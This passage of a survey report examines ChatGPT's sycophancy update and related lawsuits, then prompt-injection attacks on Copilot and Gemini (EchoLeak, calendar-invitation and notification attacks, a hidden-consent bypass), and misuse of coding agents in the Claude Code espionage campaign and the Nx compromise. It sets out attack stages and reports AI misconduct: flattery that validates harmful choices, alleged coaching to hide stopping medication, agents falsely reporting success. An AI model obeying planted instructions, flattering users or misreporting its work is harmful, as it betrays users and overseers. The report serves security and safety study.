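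A more sycophantic version undid part of this benefit but did not leave people worse off than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think the useful information in the chatbot's answers outweighed the flattery. In line with this, the ordinary chatbot made people's answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of beginners solving problems with a chatbot's help, found that a less sycophantic chatbot corrected more of their wrong beliefs. A sycophantic assistant may therefore be better than none but worse than a less sycophantic one.

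The results fit together reasonably well if the type of question matters. A chatbot can supply facts about an investment problem even while it flatters the user. In a quarrel, the missing information is often the other person's point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers mentioned the other person less. The April update affected both kinds of conversation, but neither OpenAI's posts nor these experiments measure its effect on users during those four days.

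The findings also conflict on whether people want flattery. In a test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. But participants in the economists' experiment found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like agreement only up to a point. If so, user complaints will stop a company from making its assistant too agreeable, as they did in April 2025, but will not lead it to build one that tells people when they are wrong.

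### Small percentages of a very large number

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applies these shares to the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The table repeats that calculation and adds two others, for April 2025 and December 2026, which assume the same shares.

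| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Of 500 million (April 2025) | Of 800 million (October 2025) | Of 1.2 billion (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rows cannot be added together because some people show more than one sign. The figures estimate how many users show signs of distress, but they do not show that ChatGPT caused it. Any group of several hundred million people includes many who are ill or suicidal, and some may turn to the assistant because they already feel desperate. To find out whether ChatGPT helps or harms them, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without it. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises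 a four-week randomised trial that found no significant effect from the type of chatbot use people were assigned. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may also have led them to use it more.

The estimates are also uncertain because signs of psychosis or mania are rare, so even a low rate of false alarms can distort the count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. If 700 of a million users really show these signs, a detector that finds 90 percent of them will flag 630 people. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others, that adds 999 false alarms, and the total is more than twice the true number. A detector can also miss people, so the real figure might be higher or lower than OpenAI's.

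Though uncertain, these numbers help explain why a small test can miss a serious fault. Suppose ChatGPT gives a harmful reply to 1 percent of users with signs of suicidal planning, and an update doubles this to 2 percent. Among 800 million weekly users, 12,000 more people would get a harmful reply each week. But a trial with 10,000 users would include only about 15 people with such signs, and the expected number of harmful replies would rise from 0.15 to 0.3. The company would probably see none in either version, so it would need tests written specifically for these situations.

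### The lawsuits

Several families say ChatGPT contributed to a death. In August 2025 Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, alleging that the chatbot had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm to Adam's misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Four more wrongful-death suits were reported that November. Other cases concern people who may never have used ChatGPT, including a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025, and a victim of the shooting at Florida State University that year.

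Three more suits followed in October 2026 (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT led him from Stoic philosophy to nihilism over three months. They also say that he asked it about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that it alerted nobody (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). The other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis.

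The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, sued on 27 October. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule for stopping her medication and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026) reports that eight states have also filed suits over harm to users. OpenAI called Wan's death heartbreaking and said she had used an older model, since discontinued.

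These are allegations, and the plaintiffs quote only a selection of the chat logs. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, OpenAI had not yet answered the Wan complaint in court at the time of the report, and the case joins a coordinated group of product liability claims over GPT-4o. None of the dated deaths in these reports occurred during the four days of the April update, so the suits are about how ChatGPT behaved over much longer periods. OpenAI's point about an older model does not cover every case, since it removed GPT-4o from the app on 13 February 2026 and the Habib family says their son asked about suicide on 30 March.

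### One adviser for everyone

A fault in a shared model can give many people bad advice at once, which is called correlated failure. Suppose that 1,000 people ask 1,000 different advisers the same medical question, and each adviser has a 2 percent chance of giving a dangerous answer. If the advisers err independently, about 20 people will get dangerous advice, and the number will almost never exceed 40. Now suppose that everyone asks one model, which has a 2 percent chance of a fault that makes its answer to this question dangerous for all users. The average is still 20, but there is a 98 percent chance that nobody gets dangerous advice and a 2 percent chance that all 1,000 people do.

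Most real cases fall between these extremes. A model's answers vary with the wording of the question and the random choice of tokens, and human advisers share some errors because they read the same textbooks. But the April update came close to the second case because it pushed answers in the same direction in every conversation.

Correlated errors also make a second opinion less useful. Two independent advisers who are each wrong 2 percent of the time will both be wrong once in 2,500 cases. Asking the same model again in a new chat, or asking a friend who consults the same assistant, offers much less protection. Switching to another company's product may not help much either, because Cheng and colleagues found sycophancy in all the leading models they tested.

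A central provider can, however, correct the advice everyone receives at once. No medical association could change the advice of every doctor in a country overnight. OpenAI reduced the April fault within hours and removed the update in about a day. A shared fault is also easier to recognise than thousands of unrelated mistakes, because many similar complaints arrive at the same time.

OpenAI has also used this power for slower fixes. In September 2025 it began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The following month it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. OpenAI estimates that the update reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent in the areas it measured.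 In difficult conversations, the clinicians found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Independent tests would be more convincing, since OpenAI chose the standards and published the results itself, but the improvement is large.

Users do not always welcome such corrections. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion who knew them, and OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying users. The older model stayed in the app for another six months. The ability to correct the model for everyone is less useful when the company would lose customers by doing so.

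### The same fault in an assistant that can act

In April 2025, users still had to carry out whatever ChatGPT had encouraged. Someone who wrote a furious resignation letter with its help had to paste it into an email and send it, and might have changed their mind first. A connected assistant can send the letter in the same conversation. It can also sell the user's shares, cancel their insurance or block a relative they are angry with.

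Asking the user to confirm an action may stop a planted instruction, but it offers little protection against flattery, because a user whom the assistant has just praised for a rash decision wants the action and will approve it. A better safeguard might be a delay before large or irreversible actions, or a separate model that checks the plan and took no part in the conversation.

Rolling back the model would not undo the actions it had already taken. Codex and ChatGPT Work have 35 million weekly users. If a faulty update caused a serious, irreversible mistake for one in every 10,000 of them, 3,500 people would be affected before the company fixed it. Actions can also have a combined effect that advice does not. If agents encourage thousands of nervous investors to sell on the same morning and place the orders for them, prices fall for everyone.

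Training on user ratings could also reward agents for reporting success when they have failed. Users often judge a task by the agent's own report, because checking the work would take as long as doing it. An agent that says it cancelled a subscription may get a thumbs-up even if it cancelled the wrong one, while an agent that admits the mistake may get a lower rating. Providers can reduce this risk by scoring the actual result, for example by checking whether a booking exists. This is harder for tasks without a clear result, such as answering a week of personal email in a way the user won't regret.

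## Instructions hidden in emails and invitations: Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini

In 2023, an attacker targeting Bing Chat had to get the victim to open a web page the attacker had prepared. By 2025, Microsoft's and Google's assistants also read emails and calendar invitations, which an attacker can send straight to the victim's account. Researchers used an email to make Copilot leak company data, and invitations to make Gemini open the windows of a flat. Microsoft and Google fixed these weaknesses before the details became public, but researchers soon found similar ones in Gemini.

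### EchoLeak: a leak from an unopened email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails, chats and documents. More than 10,000 businesses were using it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means that when an employee asks a question, software searches the material the employee is allowed to read and copies the best matches into the model's context. These matches can include messages from outside the company.

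In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found a way to exploit this and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, later described the attack for the public. EchoLeak has the number CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It has four stages:

1. **Arrival.** The attacker sends an employee an email that contains only text, so there is no malware for a virus scanner to find. The employee does not need to open it.
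2. **Retrieval.** Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work, and the search returns the email together with internal documents. Willison (2025) explains that the email covered several subjects an employee might ask about, which made this more likely.
3. **Collection.** Following the planted instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into a web address in its answer.
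4. **Exfiltration.** The address appears to belong to an image. The program that displays the answer tries to load the image, and this request takes the data to the attacker's server.

Security experts call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. The attack only works if the victim uses Copilot, but someone whose employer pays for it will probably do so eventually. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee would have seen an ordinary answer with what looked like a broken image.

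Microsoft had three defences that could have stopped the attack. A classifier trained to recognise planted instructions checked incoming text, but the email got through because it read like a normal request to a colleague. Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common way. A security policy allowed images to load only from approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that could fetch pages from other sites, so the data could leave through Microsoft's servers.

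Each defence checked for a particular sign of an attack, and the researchers found a version of the attack without that sign. None of the defences kept a stranger's email out of the context that held the confidential documents.

Microsoft began repairs in April and finished them on its own servers in May, so customers did not have to install anything. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips those links and images from outside messages, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in certain contexts. The second change addresses the underlying problem more directly, but it makes the assistant less useful, because an employee who asks what a supplier has offered needs Copilot to read the supplier's email.

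### How serious EchoLeak was

Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that both records describe an attack over the network that needs no special privileges and no action by the user. The scores measure how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage this could do, not whether anyone has exploited it. Microsoft reported no known use of EchoLeak against customers.

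Aim Labs described EchoLeak as the first zero-click vulnerability discovered in an AI system, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case in which planted instructions caused "concrete data exfiltration" from an AI product in use. But the researchers are the only people known to have exfiltrated data this way, and Rehberger had already shown something similar with ChatGPT's plugins in 2023.

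Copilot had a similar vulnerability before EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes a vulnerability from February 2024 in which an email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024, and half a year later Aim Labs had an attack on Copilot that worked without a click.

### Invitations that reached a phone and a home

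While Microsoft was still dealing with EchoLeak, Google learned of a similar problem with Gemini. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Gemini on the web, in the phone app and in Google Assistant. They ran all the experiments on their own accounts and in their own surroundings. They reported their results to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them in August.

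The attacker needs only the victim's email address. The planted text can be in the title of a calendar invitation, the subject line of an email or the name of a shared document. Depending on the settings, Google Calendar adds invitations from anyone, and the researchers think most people never change those settings. When the user asks Gemini about the week's appointments, the planted title enters its context along with the genuine ones.

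Google had already tried to contain such attacks. Gemini divides its work among specialised agents, such as one for the calendar, one for smart-home devices and one for the phone's own functions. Only a central model can start these agents, so text planted in the calendar could not directly call the smart-home agent. But the calendar agent passes its results, including any planted text, to the central model. The researchers' text delayed the harmful action until the user's next message, which could be an ordinary "thanks", because the central model could then start another agent.

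The researchers describe 14 scenarios. They rated the risk of each for Gemini as they found it, and again for a version with the defences they proposed.

| What happens to the user | Access used | Risk as found | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom streams live video of the user | phone apps | critical | medium |
| Connected windows open | smart home | critical | medium |
| Someone steals emails | mailbox, phone browser | critical | medium |
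| A worm spreads to the user's contacts | mailbox, phone browser | critical | medium |
| Someone steals meeting details | calendar, phone browser | very high | medium |
| Gemini directs the user to a phishing site | Gemini's answers | very high | medium |
| Gemini insults or threatens the user | Gemini's answers | high | low |
| The boiler switches on | smart home | high | low |
| The lights switch on or off | smart home | high | low |
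| Someone learns the user's rough location | phone browser | high | low |
| Gemini promotes an investment | Gemini's answers | medium | very low |
| Calendar events disappear or appear | calendar | medium | very low |
| The phone downloads a file | phone browser | medium | very low |
| Gemini repeats disinformation | long-term memory | low | very low |

The evidence is stronger for some rows than for others. Nassi and colleagues argue that email theft could lead to a worm, but they did not build one. For disinformation, they rely on an earlier demonstration by Rehberger, and they infer the phishing case from their experiment with unwanted investment tips. In the email test, they stole only the subject line of a message. The attacks that opened other apps worked only on Android.

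Even so, the experiments went further than EchoLeak, in which Aim Labs had to extract data through an image because Microsoft 365 Copilot could not send emails on its own. Gemini could operate devices and start other apps, which then used their own permissions. Someone who had allowed Zoom to use the camera had not expected a stranger to use that permission through an invitation.

### What the risk ratings measure

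The researchers adapted their method from a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each scenario gets an impact score and a likelihood score, and a table combines the two. The impact score is the worst of four separate ratings for financial, operational, safety and privacy damage. The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each rated from zero to three, with higher ratings for easier attacks.

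A typical invitation attack scores three points because a laptop is enough, two because it takes the skills of a computer science graduate, and three because it can happen at any time. It scores two more because the attacker must know an email address, three because preparation takes less than a day, and two because the victim only has to do something routine. These six scores average 2.5, and an average of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely".

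This score measures how easy an attack is, not how often it will happen. The six factors leave out how many people would want to open a stranger's windows and how reliably Gemini follows the planted text. Basing each rating on the worst impact also pushes ratings up. Opening the windows is rated critical because someone could photograph a resident through them, but the researchers rated the burglary risk one level lower.

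Nassi and colleagues conclude that 73 percent of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but in their own list it is ten of 14, or 71 percent. The figures probably differ because their table lists the Zoom attack twice, once for invitations and once for emails. Both percentages depend on which scenarios they chose to include, so neither measures the share of Gemini's functions that are dangerous.

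The lower ratings in the last column of the table above are predictions that assume Google would isolate its agents from one another, check their inputs and outputs, limit how many can run in a row and ask users to confirm risky actions. Another safeguard would compare what Gemini does with and without the outside data. The researchers estimated that an attacker would then need a doctorate-level understanding of AI, a cluster of specialised processors, inside knowledge of the defences and several months.

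### Google's response

Google asked for 90 days to prepare a fix. In a statement of 26 June 2025, which Nassi and colleagues print in full, it said it had accelerated work already in progress. According to the statement, Gemini now required explicit approval before potentially risky operations involving a user's Workspace data, other apps or devices. Google said it had also improved its removal of suspicious web addresses and its classifiers for planted instructions. It reported rerunning the researchers' attacks with many variations and finding the new defences robust.

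The statement thanks the researchers but calls their scenarios "theoretical". That is a strange word for attacks they had filmed on Google's live products, although no victims were known.

### What worked again after the fixes

One of the three researchers, Or Yair, then looked for a way around the new defences. On Android, Gemini can read notifications aloud and reply to them. *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), Yair's account for his employer, SafeBreach, shows that planted text could arrive in any message that triggers a notification, including texts and messages from WhatsApp, Slack, Signal or Instagram.

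Google's defences stopped the earlier method. Gemini refused every time Yair tried to postpone an action until the user's next reply. But if Gemini first asked whether to open the window and the user said yes, the window opened. Yair concluded that the system probably checked whether the user's reply made sense as an answer to Gemini's last question.

He therefore made Gemini ask for permission in a form that the user would not hear or understand, alongside a harmless question. The user answered "yes" to the harmless question, and the system took this as consent to the action. A confirmation step gives little protection if users don't know what they are confirming. Many people use the voice assistant when they can't look at the phone, for example while driving, and blind users would always be in this position.

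With this method, Yair could again control home devices and start a Zoom video stream. The Zoom demonstration was partly staged, because he had set the test phone to load a local server instead of a real website. A real attacker would have needed a suitable site that Google's filter considered safe.

Yair also achieved two things that had not worked before:

- Gemini could attribute an invented message to one of the user's real contacts, even if the attacker did not know any of their names. In one demonstration, a false message from a manager asked the user to upload research documents to a shared folder.
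- Gemini could store false information in its long-term memory or set up a recurring task, such as reading out the user's recent messages every evening. Because the memory belongs to the Google account, a message to the phone might also affect Gemini on the user's computer or smart speaker.

SafeBreach reported all this on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement. Google confirmed on 14 November that an improved classifier stopped the attacks, and SafeBreach published them in June 2026. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had used the technique outside the research.

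The episode casts doubt on the prediction that a successful attack on a defended Gemini would take a cluster of processors and months of preparation. Yair describes working by trial and error. The comparison is not exact, because he knew the system unusually well and Google may not have adopted every defence in the form he and his colleagues had proposed.

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed that text planted in the description of a calendar invitation could make Gemini summarise the user's private meetings and write the summary into a new calendar event, exposing it to the attacker (SecurityWeek, *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*). Google had already mitigated the problem by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026).

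Çıtak (2026) reports in *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* that Miggo's attack got past Gemini's existing defences. Better filtering of web addresses would not have helped much, because the data left through the calendar. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, attributed the attack to Gemini's automatic reading of event data (quoted in Security Boulevard, *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats*, 2026). Gemini needs to read this data to answer questions about someone's day.

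In April 2026 Google acknowledged that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that one "solves" before moving on (Gavish, 2026, *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*). Individual repairs also take months. Microsoft needed about four months from the report of EchoLeak to the final fix, and Google needed about four months for the invitations and three for the notifications. Users were exposed during that time and had no way of knowing it.

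### Three conditions for data theft

Five days after EchoLeak became public, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, set out the conditions under which planted text can lead to the theft of data. They follow from the attacker's position. Someone who wants a company's documents but has no account there can't read them or put questions to its assistant. To steal them with the assistant's help, the attacker needs all of the following:

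- **Private data.** The assistant can read something that the attacker can't, or there would be nothing to gain.
- **Untrusted content.** Text from the attacker can enter the assistant's context, or the attacker would have no way to instruct it.
- **A way to send data out.** Something the assistant does can transmit information to a place where the attacker can see it. Otherwise the assistant may collect the documents, but they stay with their owner.

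The theft fails if any of the three conditions is missing, even if the model follows every planted instruction. When all three are present, success depends on whether the model follows the instructions, which Willison expects it to do often but not every time.

The conditions also fit ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT that *Compositional Threat Analysis* covers alongside EchoLeak. ChatGPT's Deep Research function, which searches many sources to write a report, could read a connected Gmail account. A malicious email made Deep Research look for sensitive messages and visit a web address containing what it found. A researcher reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

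| Attack | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | company emails and documents | email | image that loads automatically |
| ShadowLeak | Gmail inbox | email | web page that ChatGPT visits |
| Theft of emails and meetings from Gemini | email subjects, meeting titles | email or invitation | the phone's browser |
| Miggo's attack on Gemini | details of private meetings | invitation | new calendar event |

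A company can stop such a leak by removing any one of the three. Copilot without access to company data would be safe from EchoLeak, but few businesses would pay for it. Microsoft could keep all outside emails out of Copilot's searches, but Copilot would then give worse answers about customers and suppliers. Blocking the route by which data leaves would inconvenience users least, because hardly anyone needs an office assistant to load images from unknown websites.

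Willison lists 14 other products and features with this kind of vulnerability between April 2023 and February 2025, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and Anthropic. In almost all cases, the company quickly fixed the flaw, usually by blocking the route data could leave by.

The last column of the table shows the weakness of this approach. Each attack used a different way out, and some of them are functions that people want, such as creating calendar events. Willison also points out that no company can close every route when users combine tools from different makers. The maker of an email connector can't know whether the user will also install a connector that publishes web pages.

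### Harm that needs no leak

The three conditions explain theft, but an attacker can open a window with only planted text in the context and a tool that controls the window. If Google had blocked every way to send data out of Gemini, the thefts of emails and meetings would have failed, but the attacks would still have turned on the boiler and deleted calendar events. Removing Gemini's access to private emails would not have protected the windows either.

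Blocking untrusted content would prevent both kinds of harm, because the attacker's instructions would never reach Gemini. But Gemini then couldn't read new invitations or messages, which is much of what people want it for.

For actions inside the user's accounts or home, it matters more whether the user notices in time to undo them. Nassi and colleagues rated deleting a calendar event as minor because the user can restore it, which assumes the user notices before missing the meeting. They also point out that someone who is away may not discover for hours or days that the boiler is on.

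Even if an assistant cannot send data out itself, an attacker can use it to trick the user into doing so. In Yair's demonstration with the manager's message, Gemini only read out a false request, and an employee who believed it would have uploaded the documents themselves. Limits on what Gemini can send would not prevent this. The request came from the user's own assistant and had a colleague's name on it, so it might have seemed less suspicious than an email from an unknown address.

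### Evidence of attacks on real people

All the attacks on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini described so far were demonstrations by researchers, and none has a known victim. That is only partly reassuring, because these attacks leave few traces. With ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers sent out the data, so the transfer might not have appeared in any records on the victim's computer or company network. In such cases, outsiders largely have to rely on the provider to find out whether anyone exploited the flaw.

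The best evidence of real attempts comes from the public web. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers first searched for phrases typical of planted instructions. Most of the matches were harmless articles about prompt injection. The researchers then used Gemini to check whether the text seemed out of place on the page, and people reviewed the results.

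Many of the genuine examples posed little threat. Some site owners had hidden jokes meant to change an assistant's tone, or instructions on how to summarise the page. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business or to stay away from the site. Google found few attempts to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than the attacks researchers had published in 2025. Several pages contained commands to delete all the files on a user's computer, but Google thought they were unlikely to work.

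The number of malicious examples rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the counts, and the rise may not mean much if the starting number was very low. Google expects more and better attacks because assistants can now do more for an attacker and criminals can automate part of the work.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reached a more alarming conclusion the month before. Its *Fooling AI Agents* documents instructions planted on live websites. According to VPNCentral's *Indirect prompt injection attacks are no longer theoretical*, the team identified 22 techniques for constructing them, and one page contained 24 attempts. The purposes of the planted instructions included manipulating search results, destroying data and triggering unauthorised payments. Unit 42 also found what it considers its first case of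 planted text meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

The two reports are compatible. Unit 42 shows that some people are using the technique with criminal intent, while Google's much wider search suggests that such people are still rare and mostly unskilled. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security firm Forcepoint published more real examples in the same week as Google. But an instruction planted on a website harms someone only if an assistant reads the page, obeys the text and has the access to do damage. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one of the first large academic studies of the question, describes the real-world impact of such attacks as still unclear when the research began.

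These studies also did not search the places where Copilot and Gemini were vulnerable. Common Crawl does not contain private emails, calendar invitations or WhatsApp messages, and Google also left out most social media. Microsoft and Google run many of the world's mailboxes and could search them for planted instructions. A count of how many they find, and how many their assistants followed, would be a far better measure of the danger to users than a search of the web.

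## Connected assistants in the hands of attackers

Criminals and spies can mislead someone else's assistant with instructions hidden in emails and invitations, as the researchers did. They can also open their own account and use an assistant to attack other people, or take over one already installed on a victim's computer. Security firms and AI developers have documented both since the summer of 2025. Most cases involve programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which anyone can buy and which can read files and run programs.

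### The espionage campaign with Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by Claude Code users. It attributed this with high confidence to GTG-1002, its name for a group working for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group attacked roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

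The group connected Claude to ordinary security-testing software through the Model Context Protocol. People chose the targets, and Claude examined their systems, found weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from examining a system to breaking in.

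In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. If each four hours of Claude's work needs ten minutes of review, one person could in theory supervise 24 intrusions at once.

Claude's mistakes made this harder. The model often overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check every result. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. But it is weak protection, because every improvement in accuracy that helps ordinary customers also reduces it.

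Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but that did not stop the group. The company eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security experts were unimpressed. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much out of models that frustrate everyone else. Other critics pointed out that the attackers had few successes and used familiar software that defenders already knew how to detect.

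Anthropic also published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have targeted them. It did not answer BleepingComputer's requests for technical details, according to the site's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused the company of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence.

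Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story, since it recommends AI as a defence against the attacks it describes. Outsiders can't verify the figure of 80 to 90 percent, which measures the amount of work and is a poor guide to how much each part mattered. Anthropic also corrected its summary a day after publication. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but meant thousands in total, often several per second.

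The campaign may still have taken place despite these objections. The low success rate is a weaker objection than it seems, because a spy agency may be content with a handful of valuable targets if the failed attempts take only minutes of human attention. The doubts about autonomy are more serious. Only evidence from other organisations could settle them, and some of it appeared in 2026.

### The Nx compromise

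In the second case, the attackers used their victims' own assistants. Nx is a free tool for building software, with about 6 million installations a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers stole a credential that let them publish new versions of Nx. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to the Nx team's own account (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*), or just over five according to Kurmi (2025) of the security firm StepSecurity.

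Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a hidden program. It copied passwords and access keys, then checked whether the computer had a programming assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If so, it instructed the assistant to look for files that might contain more secrets. It then published what it had collected on the victim's account at GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

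*s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis of the leaked data by the security firm Wiz, reports that over 1,700 users had secrets exposed this way. The attackers then used stolen keys to make more than 6,700 private code collections public. Wiz warned over 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

The assistants contributed little to this damage. About half the victims had one installed, and some of those assistants lacked credit or a working login. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon's assistant, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but a default setting that confined it to the current project's folder stopped the search in almost a quarter of its runs. In many other runs, an assistant searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

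The AI part of the attack worked in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 working secrets in the 20,000 files it attributes to this search, compared with more than 2,000 leaked in the attack as a whole. A refusal protected only the files that the assistant would have found, because the hidden program had already copied other secrets without using the assistant. Refusals also depended on the wording of the request, which the attackers changed several times. The folder restriction was more dependable because it did not require the model to recognise bad intentions.

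### Why intruders want an installed assistant

An assistant can be useful even to an intruder who can already run programs on someone's computer. An ordinary program can only look for things its author thought of, such as files with certain names, but an assistant can work from a general description and adapt its search to an unfamiliar computer. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), the security researcher Paul McCarty compares using an assistant this way to "living off the land", in which intruders use trusted software already on a machine and so have less to bring with them.

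Connected assistants also appeal to attackers because they have standing permissions. An intruder who controls an assistant gets the access its owner has already granted, perhaps months ago, such as permission to open files or read a mailbox. Security software may not flag an assistant that opens hundreds of files, since assistants normally do this. Malicious add-ons, which were a danger to OpenClaw users in early 2026, give attackers another way to exploit the same permissions.

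Attackers who steal a key to an AI service may leave its owner to pay for their attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which criminals stole a company's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Such a theft can also mislead investigators, because the activity appears under the name of the company that owns the key.

An AI assistant inside a company may help attackers carry out a large theft, as the October 2026 attack on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suggests. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers infected one employee's computer through a fake recruitment process. They used that computer and an internal AI tool to gain control of two other engineers' devices, and nine days later they stole more than 6.3 billion dollars. This is the company's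 initial account, and it leaves open whether the attackers would have succeeded without the AI tool. The tool was for employees only, but a personal assistant linked to a mailbox and a bank account would give an intruder a similar shortcut.

### What tools add to a chatbot's advice

A chatbot without tools can explain an attack and write a program for it, but the attacker must still understand the answer, run the program, work out the cause of any errors and report them to the chatbot. A model with tools does these things itself and can repeat the cycle hundreds of times.

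Two studies by the research organisation RAND show how large the difference might be. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 157 people hacking challenges and let a randomly chosen half use chatbots. The chatbots mostly made no statistically significant difference. On the easiest challenge, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for novices with AI than for novices without it, and 5 points higher with AI among participants with technical experience. Half of the people with a chatbot had requests refused.

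Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code.

| | People with chatbots | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Models | leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 |
| Human role | did the work, with the chatbot's advice | gave simple instructions and dealt with programs that had stalled |
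| Time | up to eight hours | under an hour per challenge |
| Harder challenges | almost nobody finished | solved |
| Cost of using the models | not reported | under 20 dollars for all the challenges |

*Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, published by Black Hat MEA, describes two tests by the security firm Forescout. Tasks that had been difficult for chatbots in 2025 became achievable for some models working as agents with tools in 2026. This comparison overstates the effect of tools, because the models were newer too. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to give the 2025 models tools or test the 2026 models as plain chatbots.

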